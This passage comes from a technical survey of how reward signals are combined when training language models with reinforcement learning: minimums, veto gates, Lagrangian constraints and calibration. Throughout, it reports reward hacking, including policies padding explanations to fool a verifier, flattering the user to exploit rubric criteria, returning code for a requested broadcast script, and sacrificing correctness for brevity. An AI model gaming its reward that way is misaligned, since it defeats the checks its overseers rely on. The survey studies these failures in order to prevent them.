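The log-sigmoid sum limits faking differently, by adding less reward for each further increase in a margin. Fooling a scorer into raising a margin from −1 to +3 adds about 1.26 to the reward, while raising it from +3 to +7 adds less than 0.05. A plain sum adds 4 in each case. The log-sigmoid sum therefore discourages extreme exploitation, but raising a low score by fooling the scorer still adds a lot of reward.

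*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a policy can find a faulty scorer. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The true reward could be computed exactly, because a program could work out which facts had determined the decision. One flawed score checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones.

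The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its measured score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Another flawed score checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Every response soon received full marks, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

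Arunkumar and colleagues trained on one score at a time, so they didn't test a minimum, but their results suggest how two kinds of scorer would affect one. A scorer that gives nearly everything full marks would almost never be the lowest, so the policy would gain little by fooling it or by following its rule. A scorer that gives ordinary responses low scores but a particular trick high ones would be more dangerous, because it would often be the lowest and the policy could raise its reward by using the trick.

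### Noise and scale

The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. Suppose a response deserves 0.8 on all 23 rules, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest score would average about 0.61. With five rules it would average about 0.68, and with 100 rules about 0.55.

This bias differs between responses, so GRPO doesn't cancel it as it would a constant bias. If a second response deserves 0.65 on one rule and 1 on the other 22, its lowest score averages about 0.65, because errors rarely push any other score that low. It ranks above the first response on average, although its true minimum is lower.

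Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the best candidates, wrongly failed a criterion in 3.2% of all its verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 6.8%. If these errors are independent and equally likely on every criterion, a response that satisfies all 20 criteria in a rubric would pass them all at most 52% of the time with the better judge and 24% with the weaker one. With either judge, an average score would fall by the value of about one criterion or less.

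Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. If preference scores usually run from 2 to 5 and rule scores from 0 to 1, the preference score is never the lowest and has no effect. Even scores from two preference models may not be comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt leaves its training loss unchanged. Two models' scores could therefore be offset by different constants, making their minimum meaningless. The researchers added a term to the loss that keeps the scores near zero.

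Wang and colleagues solve the same problem differently, by comparing each response with a reference, so a margin of 0 always means the response is as good as the reference. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for general reinforcement learning, rescales each objective using the lowest and highest returns seen so far. But rescaling can also magnify a judge's noise, as Fan and colleagues found when they equalised the gains of different criteria.

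### Several models of the same objective

A minimum works better against faulty scorers when they all measure the same thing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. If at least one model's score for a response isn't too high, the minimum isn't too high either.

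The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. It labelled the data for the five smaller models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of its labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

In reranking with up to 12,500 candidates, using five models instead of one improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mean of the five scores did about as well as the minimum with clean labels. With noisy labels, the true score eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum.

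With PPO, the minimum alone reduced this decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the minimum, finding it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, because their members' errors were less alike.

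No combination removed errors that all the models shared. Policies trained for helpfulness still overused a standard answer format, and summarization policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality. If all five models overrate long answers, the lowest of their scores will still be too high. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work that reduced the computation ensembles need, for example by having several small output layers share one network.

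Scores for separate rules don't correct one another's errors in this way. Suppose a policy exploits an error in one of five helpfulness models, which then gives a useless answer 0.9 while the other four give it 0.3. The minimum is 0.3, which is about right. Now suppose the policy exploits an error in the only insult classifier, which then gives an insulting reply 0.9, while the reply's relevance and accuracy scores are 0.8. The minimum is 0.8, and the reward doesn't reflect the insult. Coste and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a minimum over rules.

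Developers could apply both ideas by using several scorers for each rule, combining their scores within each rule, and then combining the results across rules. This would multiply the compute needed for scoring, but developers could use extra scorers only for the rules whose scorers are easiest to fool.

### Few tests of a minimum over rules

Few published experiments have trained a language model on the minimum of separate rule scores. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle. He then combined the models' scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median, the geometric mean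 and a lower quantile, which focuses on the lowest-scoring third of the principles.

The policies trained with these formulas all did better than one trained with a single preference model, so splitting preference into principles seemed to help. But when GPT-4-Turbo compared the policies with one another, the differences were "indistinguishable from noise". The formulas' combined scores also predicted human preferences about equally well.

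This is weak evidence that a minimum would make no difference elsewhere. The comparison between formulas used GPT-2-medium, a very small model even then, and measured only which response was better overall. A formula that prevented rare but serious failures on one principle might barely change that measure. The fitted weighted sum gave resistance to sycophancy a negative weight, because the preferred responses in the human data were more sycophantic. A minimum would never reward sycophancy this way, but an overall comparison may not detect the difference.

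Williams's soft minimum also differs from the usual one in a way that could matter. It is a weighted average of the scores, with more weight on the low ones:

R = [r₁exp(−r₁/T) + … + rₙexp(−rₙ/T)] / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)],

where a smaller T concentrates more of the weight on the lowest score. With T = 1, scores of 0 and 1 give 0.27, while scores of 0 and 3 give 0.14. Raising a high score can therefore lower the reward, because the score's weight shrinks faster than the score grows. This breaks Williams's own requirement that the reward should move in a consistent direction as each score rises. The log-sum-exp version always rises when any score does.

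More recent uses of a soft minimum come mainly from other fields. *DPRM* (2026) uses one in models that generate scientific data, to stop high scores from offsetting low ones, and adds a small average term to break ties.

Another 2026 study, *From Structure to Validity*, changed how the criteria were weighted and grouped while keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Neither change consistently improved evaluation. The study didn't test a minimum, and it measured how well rubrics evaluate responses, not how a policy behaves after training on them. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same criteria did change the trained model, probably because a policy can learn to exploit what a formula rewards over the course of training.

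## Veto gates: Llama 2-Chat and later essential-criterion rules

A veto gate compares a score only with that score's own threshold, so the scores don't need a common scale, whereas taking their minimum would require one. If the response passes, the gated score usually isn't used in the reward.

### From filtering replies to gating rewards

Google used a gate to choose replies for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, eight months before DeepMind presented Sparrow. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a model that wrote several candidate replies, removed those a classifier judged unsafe, and picked the best of the rest for quality, meaning how sensible, specific and interesting they were. Under Sparrow's reranking formula, a popular reply could win despite a detected violation, but LaMDA's gate prevented this.

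Meta's Llama 2-Chat moved the gate into the training reward. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which the researchers kept separate because the two aims can conflict. They also tagged the prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. With h for the helpfulness score and s for the safety score, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

R = s if the prompt is tagged or s < 0.15, and R = h otherwise.

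The researchers then converted R to log(R/(1 − R)), which undoes the function σ that had mapped the scores to between 0 and 1. They standardised the result and subtracted a KL penalty. The conversion stretches both ends of the scale, so rewards of 0.01, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9 become −4.60, −1.73, 0 and 2.20.

This gate is milder than one that sets the reward to zero, because a failing response still receives its safety score. The policy therefore gets more reward for making a very unsafe response slightly safer. A passing response can also get less reward than a failing one. On an untagged prompt, for example, a safe but useless response with h = 0.05 gets less than an unsafe one with s = 0.14.

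On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect on the reward, so a response isn't penalized for being unhelpful. *Llama 2* doesn't compare this formula with a weighted sum, so we can't tell from the model's results how much the gate contributed.

### False alarms and missed violations

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but the threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). If 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and these rates hold, the gate catches 55 of them, misses 45, and wrongly flags about 7 safe responses.

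The table shows what each kind of error does to the reward on an untagged prompt, using invented scores.

| Response | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward R | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Safe, flagged (false alarm) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Unsafe, flagged | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Unsafe, passed (missed violation) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +2.20 |

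The false alarm trains the policy to avoid a good kind of answer. The missed violation is worse because it earns the highest reward of the four, so training makes responses like it more common. The gate's recall on the policy's own responses can then fall below the 0.55 measured on a fixed test set.

Tagging prompts limits the damage from missed violations. If the prompt in the table were tagged, the missed violation would earn only 0.20, and the safe response that passed would earn 0.60. The threshold therefore matters most for unsafe responses to untagged prompts.

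Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If half the test responses were unsafe, the reported figures would mean that the gate flags 6.8% of safe responses. If only 20 of 1,000 responses during training were unsafe, the same gate would catch 11 of them and wrongly flag about 67 safe ones, a precision of 14%.

### Why responses gather just above the threshold

With a gate, a high preference score can't make up for failing the rule, but a response also earns no extra reward for exceeding the threshold. When following the rule more closely lowers the preference score, the response with the highest reward is the one that only just passes.

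For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the preference score is one minus the safety score. A policy with perfect control over its safety score would get the highest reward at exactly 0.5. A real policy's responses vary, so it needs some margin. If its safety scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average reward is highest when they average 0.585, and about 4.5% of responses fail. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the best average is 0.524 and 0.7% fail.

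A more consistent policy therefore breaks the measured rule less often, but its scores move closer to the threshold. This is a problem if the scorer is inaccurate, because small errors near the threshold can change whether a response passes. Developers can compensate by setting the threshold higher than they need, but this causes more false alarms.

### Vetoes against known tricks

Some later systems use gates to stop a policy from exploiting its rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing, conversation and instruction following. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into types, and wrote a rule against them for later stages of training.

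Under this rule, a response gets no reward, whatever its other merits, if it opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for its own quality, such as a closing note that calls it well structured. The definition is narrow. For example, a response may call artificial intelligence an interesting field, because that praise isn't aimed at the question.

Huang and colleagues combine vetoes with saturation, which makes further gains on a criterion count for less once its score is high enough. The paper gives no formula for either mechanism, but a saturation formula could, for instance, treat every score above 0.8 as 0.8. Saturation discourages the policy from pushing one score to an extreme, but a high score can still offset a low one, so saturation can't replace a veto.

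The trained model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, up from 65.3. Huang and colleagues say the rule against flattery prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer. They don't report a comparison of training with and without the rule.

At each training step, *CARE* has a judge compare the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the response earned its score through a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The new rule required a broadcast script.

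The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the new rules as vetoes and, separately, with the same kind of rules averaged into the reward. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New rules, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New rules as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| New rules as vetoes, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

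Vetoes did better than averaging on every benchmark. This is the most direct evidence here that the gate itself helps, though the differences are modest and the table includes no measure of variation between runs.

The last row shows the risk of vetoing on a bad rule. The judge had to recognise tricks without the reference answer, and human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had the reference. On two of the three benchmarks, the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the original rubric alone. The judge could change ordinary criteria as well as add vetoes, so badly rewritten criteria may have caused part of that drop.

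### Essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from May 2026, also uses a gate to enforce the main requirements of a task, in this case answering questions about images. Each prompt has a rubric of about three criteria on average, each marked essential or additional. A mask sets the weighted sum to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail can't make up for missing the essentials. A separate mask zeroes responses that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

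The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared their method with ordinary training on verifiable answers. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Verifiable answers only | Rubrics with mask |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains can't be credited to the mask, because the method also changed the criteria, the way a model scored them, and their scaling. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably raises all the trained models' scores somewhat.

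Their ablations test the scorer, not the mask. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the correct answer, and a program then compares the two. Removing this program raised the share of criteria wrongly given credit from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the scorer, and from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that discussed the problem but never answered it.

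One such response described how a power station turns water into steam but never named the boiler, which was the answer. A judge gave it full credit, while the extraction method found no answer and gave it zero. This kind of error matters more under a mask than in a plain sum, because wrongly passing an essential criterion also lets the response earn points for all the others.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the veto to specific mistakes instead of missing essentials. Its rubrics for image questions include pitfalls, such as describing an object that isn't in the image. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every criterion the response met.

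### When every response fails

A gate can give every response in a GRPO group a reward of zero, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose a response must meet five essential criteria and meets each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It meets all five only 7.8% of the time, so all eight responses in a group fail 52% of the time. In a group of 64, all the responses fail only 0.6% of the time, but larger groups take more computation.

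A different problem arises when only one response in a group passes the gate. In a group of eight, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.3 or 0.9, so it reinforces a mediocre response, or an unsafe one that wrongly passed, as strongly as an excellent one.

*Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* points out that some responses may satisfy a criterion but still receive zero or negative advantages because their total reward is low, so the policy doesn't learn to satisfy that criterion. A veto can easily cause this. If the only response that meets a difficult criterion fails a gate, and at least one other passes, training makes the response that met the criterion less likely.

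One remedy is to choose prompts of suitable difficulty. The image-question researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut ViRL from 38,870 prompts to 9,551 and lowered the average starting reward from 0.82 to 0.42. This filter removes prompts that are too easy but keeps those on which every response fails. Huang and colleagues remove both extremes by keeping only prompts whose scores fall in a middle range.

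Rescaling scores within each group can also restore some differences between responses. If four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on an essential criterion with a threshold of 0.5, all four fail. Stretching these scores to run from 0 to 1 would give the highest-scoring response full credit even though it failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* instead stretches scores only up to 0.5 when no response exceeds the threshold, so these four become 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5. The mask counts 0.5 as partly met, so the best response can still earn a reward if it fully meets the other essential criteria. If all four responses score exactly zero, rescaling can't separate them.

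The same step can veto a good response. Suppose scores on each of two essential criteria run from 0.92 to 0.99 within a group. Rescaling maps 0.92 to 0.5 and 0.99 to 1, so a response with 0.98 on both criteria gets 0.93 on both. Under the published formulas, the mask treats a criterion with a rescaled score below 1 as only partly met, and two partly met criteria reduce the reward to zero.

V-Rubrics normalises each criterion separately, much as GDPO does, so the policy can still learn from any criterion on which the responses differ. Llama 2-Chat's formula avoids most ties by giving failing responses graded scores. Other methods replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one.

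A narrower penalty also preserves more information. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents, scoring each run from −1 to 1 on tool choice, tool inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Breaking a strict criterion lowers only the score for its own category, so high scores in other categories can again compensate for the violation. With equal weights, a run that scores −1 for its tool inputs and 1 in the other three categories still earns 0.5.

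Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with a reward made only of yes-or-no conditions multiplied together. On a harmful request, for example, the agent earned 1 if it finished, refused and called no tools, and otherwise earned 0. For Qwen3-8B, the average rate of unsafe behaviour across four tests fell from 52.7% to 24.2% with the multiplied conditions and to 15.9% with RUBAS, while accuracy on a tool-use test was similar, at 80.8% and 79.5%. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0% on the tool-use test after training with the multiplied conditions and 71.0% with RUBAS. Two further training runs with the multiplied conditions also failed. The two rewards differ in what they check as well as how they combine the checks, so the collapse may not be due to the gate alone.

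RUBAS still has one all-or-nothing rule, a fixed reward of −0.5 for a run that reaches the token limit before finishing. A finished run can score lower than that if it breaks enough criteria, so an agent doing badly can get a higher reward by continuing until it reaches the limit.

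## Constraints: penalties whose size is adjusted during training

Developers often know how many violations they can accept. For example, they may allow harmful help in at most 2% of replies to dangerous requests. Constrained training starts from this limit and adjusts the penalty during training to try to meet it. Veto thresholds and fixed penalties don't set the limit directly. With a fixed penalty, developers have to train a model, measure how often it breaks the rule, change the penalty and train again.

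### The Lagrangian and its updates

Let p be the preference score and vₖ the violation score for rule k, for example 1 if a response breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to

maximise E[p] subject to E[vₖ] ≤ εₖ for every rule k,

where E is the average over prompts and responses, and εₖ is the limit. The Lagrangian combines the goal and the limits:

L = E[p] − λ₁(E[v₁] − ε₁) − … − λₙ(E[vₙ] − εₙ).

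Each λₖ is a multiplier, which can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. After each batch of responses, the multiplier for rule k becomes

max(0, λₖ + η(v̂ₖ − εₖ)),

where v̂ₖ is the violation rate in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The multiplier therefore rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. The limits are the same for every response, so the reward for one response is p − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙvₙ. At any moment this is a weighted sum, and a high enough preference score can still outweigh a violation.

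Suppose the limit is 10%, η is 5, λ starts at 1, and breaking the rule typically raises the preference score by 1.8 points. With invented violation rates, four updates look like this:

| Batch | λ | Net gain from breaking the rule | Violation rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 30% | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 20% | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 10% | 0 | 2.5 |
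| 4 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 4% | −0.3 | 2.2 |

In the first batch, breaking the rule still gives a higher total reward than following it. From the second batch it no longer does, and violations become rarer. If λ later falls below 1.8, breaking the rule gives the higher reward again and violations become more common, so the violation rate can swing back and forth around the limit.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to training on human feedback. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then separately ranked responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data.

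An ordinary preference score has no natural zero, so any limit on its average would be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. The researchers considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Their update multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it:

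new λ = λ × exp(αλ(average cost − limit)).

In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04, so an average cost 2 points above the limit would raise λ to 1.08.

In each round, the researchers collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of responses from the final model. Ratings fitted to human comparisons imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

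The new data and prompts contributed to these gains, so a comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes, but GPT-4 judged that those models improved less over Alpaca-7B than models trained with Safe RLHF. A weight between the ones tested might have done better.

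### Stopping where a score stops tracking quality

Dai and colleagues used a constraint to limit harm. In the same month, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to limit reward hacking. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a proxy for true quality.

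To find the limits, the researchers first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. True quality rose with the reward and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality peaked a proxy point. But the two rewards are correlated, so raising one changes how far the other can be raised before quality falls. So they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards and used its highest point to set a target for each.

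In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while its average score on each reward matches that reward's target. A multiplier can be positive, to reward higher scores when the average is below the target, or negative, to penalise them when the average is above it.

This version ended training with higher quality than a weighted sum with fixed weights. Those weights were the best from ten trial runs, as many as the search for the targets had used. This version was also more stable when trained for three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets found for each reward separately. Another version, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its target, was less stable and did worse.

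Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the targets within a single run, periodically checking true quality and moving towards better combinations. This saved a lot of computation, though one search stopped at a local optimum. All these methods need some access to true quality, which would normally mean paying people to rate responses during training. The tests used only two rewards and no human ratings.

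### What followed

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented Moskovitz and colleagues' method with a language model as the reward model and found the multipliers hard to train. The function that kept them between −1 and 1 also slowed their updates, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its target. Clipping the multipliers at −1 and 1 instead worked better.

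*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary training on human feedback, because it updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

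### Safety as a Budget

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, set two limits for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text. The model should give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. The second limit matters because a model can meet the first by refusing everything. Han trained with GRPO and scored responses with an existing judge, either the commercial Jev or an open model with 4 billion parameters. Neither limit worked properly at first, for two reasons.

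A scorer can rank responses well but get their average wrong. On harmless requests, the open model gave an average refusal probability of 18%, although the policy had refused only 2% of them. The refusal multiplier rises whenever this average is above the limit, which was 10%. With scores 16 points too high, the average could fall to the limit only if the true refusal rate were −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore kept rising, to 2.8 in one run, and pushed the policy away from refusing even though it rarely refused. This pressure also weakened the limit on harmful help.

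Han confirmed the effect by distorting Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.5. Both multipliers then rose to their maximum of 10 in all three runs, so the maximum determined the outcome instead of the limit. Cubing each probability turns 0.1 into 0.001. Both multipliers then returned to zero, and the policy gave harmful help on 12.2% of test prompts, no better than without limits.

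The remedy is to calibrate the scores. Han fitted a function that converts the scorer's probabilities into rates that match labelled responses. With about 200 labels per question, this reduced the open model's average error to around one percentage point. Only the penalty and the multiplier's update use the converted scores. The rest of the reward uses the original scores, because the conversion gives many slightly different responses the same score, which would remove differences that GRPO could learn from.

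GRPO's division by the standard deviation caused the other failure. The reward for a harmful request is 1 − (1 + λ)h, where h is the probability of harmful help. Because this reward depends only on h, the division cancels the factor 1 + λ, so raising λ has no effect. Han tried two remedies: subtracting the mean without dividing, and normalising each score separately before applying the multiplier, much as GDPO does.

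The table shows how often the trained policy gave harmful help on about 1,025 test prompts, averaged over three runs with the open scorer.

| Advantage | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Mean subtracted only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Scores normalised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Both repairs are therefore necessary. In the best version, the refusal rate on 100 harmless test queries rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, well within the limit. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful help to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of those harmless queries.

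Han's test of fixed penalties complicates the comparison in Safe RLHF. In one run with Jev, the multiplier for harm peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42, and the policy gave harmful help on 7.6% of test prompts. With a fixed penalty of 2, the rate was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from 7.6%. With a fixed penalty of 1.42, it was 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. So a fixed penalty can work as well as an adjusted one, but the right value is hard to find, and even the multiplier's final value can be a poor choice. The right penalty also depends on the scorer. With the open model as scorer, a fixed penalty of 2 gave a rate of 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for calibrated limits in the same setting.

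The evidence comes mainly from 80-step training runs of one small policy. The judge that measured harm had also labelled the responses used for calibration, but calibrating with a different model's labels gave a similar result (6.6% instead of 6.1%). Harm was higher overall when measured by a stricter judge with access to the images, but the calibrated limits still performed better.

### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

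A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. Making the first response even safer would allow the second to get worse without exceeding the limit.

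Another experiment started training from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost didn't make the model safer, because it already met the constraint.

Peng and colleagues solve this by counting only costs above zero. The penalty becomes λ × max(0, cost), so the two responses contribute 0 and 5, and the safe one can't offset the other. The average of max(0, cost) is zero only if no response is unsafe. In their experiments, each batch then contained fewer unsafe responses. However, as with a veto, responses may cluster just on the safe side of the boundary, and an unsafe response that the cost model wrongly places there receives no penalty.

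Han's violation scores run from 0 to 1, so a very safe response can't earn unlimited credit. But a 10% limit allows one response in ten to be completely harmful if the other nine are harmless, and a score between 0 and 1 may not distinguish a mild violation from a catastrophic one.

Another approach is to limit the worst costs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst fraction of responses. If nine responses cost −3 and one costs 20, the overall average is −0.7, but the average over the worst tenth is 20.

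Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They sort each model's costs, measure how much the new model has improved at each rank, and require the total improvement to reach a set amount. Developers can give more weight to the worst ranks, or count only those. The total ignores ranks where the new model has become worse, so without such weights, large improvements in already safe responses could meet the requirement even if a few responses have become more harmful. The paper's guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if no rank gets worse.

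The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven ways of weighting the ranks. The cost model used in training rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, and between 88% and 97% of the new method's, depending on the weighting. The weighting that counted only the worst costs reached 97%, but its responses were less helpful than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so its advantage on unfamiliar prompts is uncertain.

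### Many rules, many multipliers

Safe RLHF adjusted one multiplier, while Moskovitz and colleagues and Han each adjusted two. A list of rules like Sparrow's would need 23, one for each rule. Adjusting one multiplier changes the policy's behaviour on every rule, which then changes the other multipliers. Han's runs show how errors can spread even between two multipliers. With only the mean subtracted and one run per setting, the rate of harmful help was 12.7% with raw scores. Calibrating only the harm scores lowered it to 8.7%, calibrating only the refusal scores lowered it to 8.1%, and calibrating both lowered it to 7.1%.

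Some limits may also be impossible to meet together. If no policy can satisfy both a limit on legal advice and a limit on unhelpful answers, for instance, at least one multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. The reward is then a weighted sum whose weights depend on the maximum the developers chose.

Updates to the multiplier are noisy when violations are rare. Each of Han's batches had 32 responses. If a policy broke a rule in exactly 1% of its responses, 72% of such batches would contain no violation and the rest would show a rate of at least 3%. With a limit of 1%, the multiplier would usually drift down and occasionally jump up, even though the policy was exactly at the limit. Averaging over several batches reduces this noise but delays the response to a real change. Calibration adds more work, since 200 labels for each of 23 rules would require 4,600 labels.

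Agnihotri notes that methods based on multipliers often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that even when theory guarantees convergence, the guarantee often applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the last one, which developers would normally use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for several constraints at once, with an update designed to make the final policy converge.

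## Correctness and brevity: when the easier reward displaces the harder one

Many training runs combine a primary reward, such as one for correct answers, with an auxiliary reward that should only refine how the model succeeds, such as one for short answers. Short answers are much easier to write than correct ones, so a model can raise the combined reward by learning to be brief and giving up on correctness. Li and colleagues use the term "multi-reward hacking" for cases where the combined reward rises while performance on the primary task falls, even if each reward is reasonable on its own. They prove that it happens in a simplified model of training, propose a remedy, and test the remedy on mathematics and programming.

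### A model with two rewards

In the model, both rewards are 1 or 0, and the policy has three actions for a prompt. The first earns nothing. The second, the auxiliary-favouring action, always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally the primary one. The third, the primary-favouring action, can earn the primary reward but sometimes doesn't.

Two probabilities describe the task. Compatibility, η, is the chance that either of the last two actions earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary-favouring action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

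| Outcome | Auxiliary-favouring | Primary-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a plain sum gives these average rewards:

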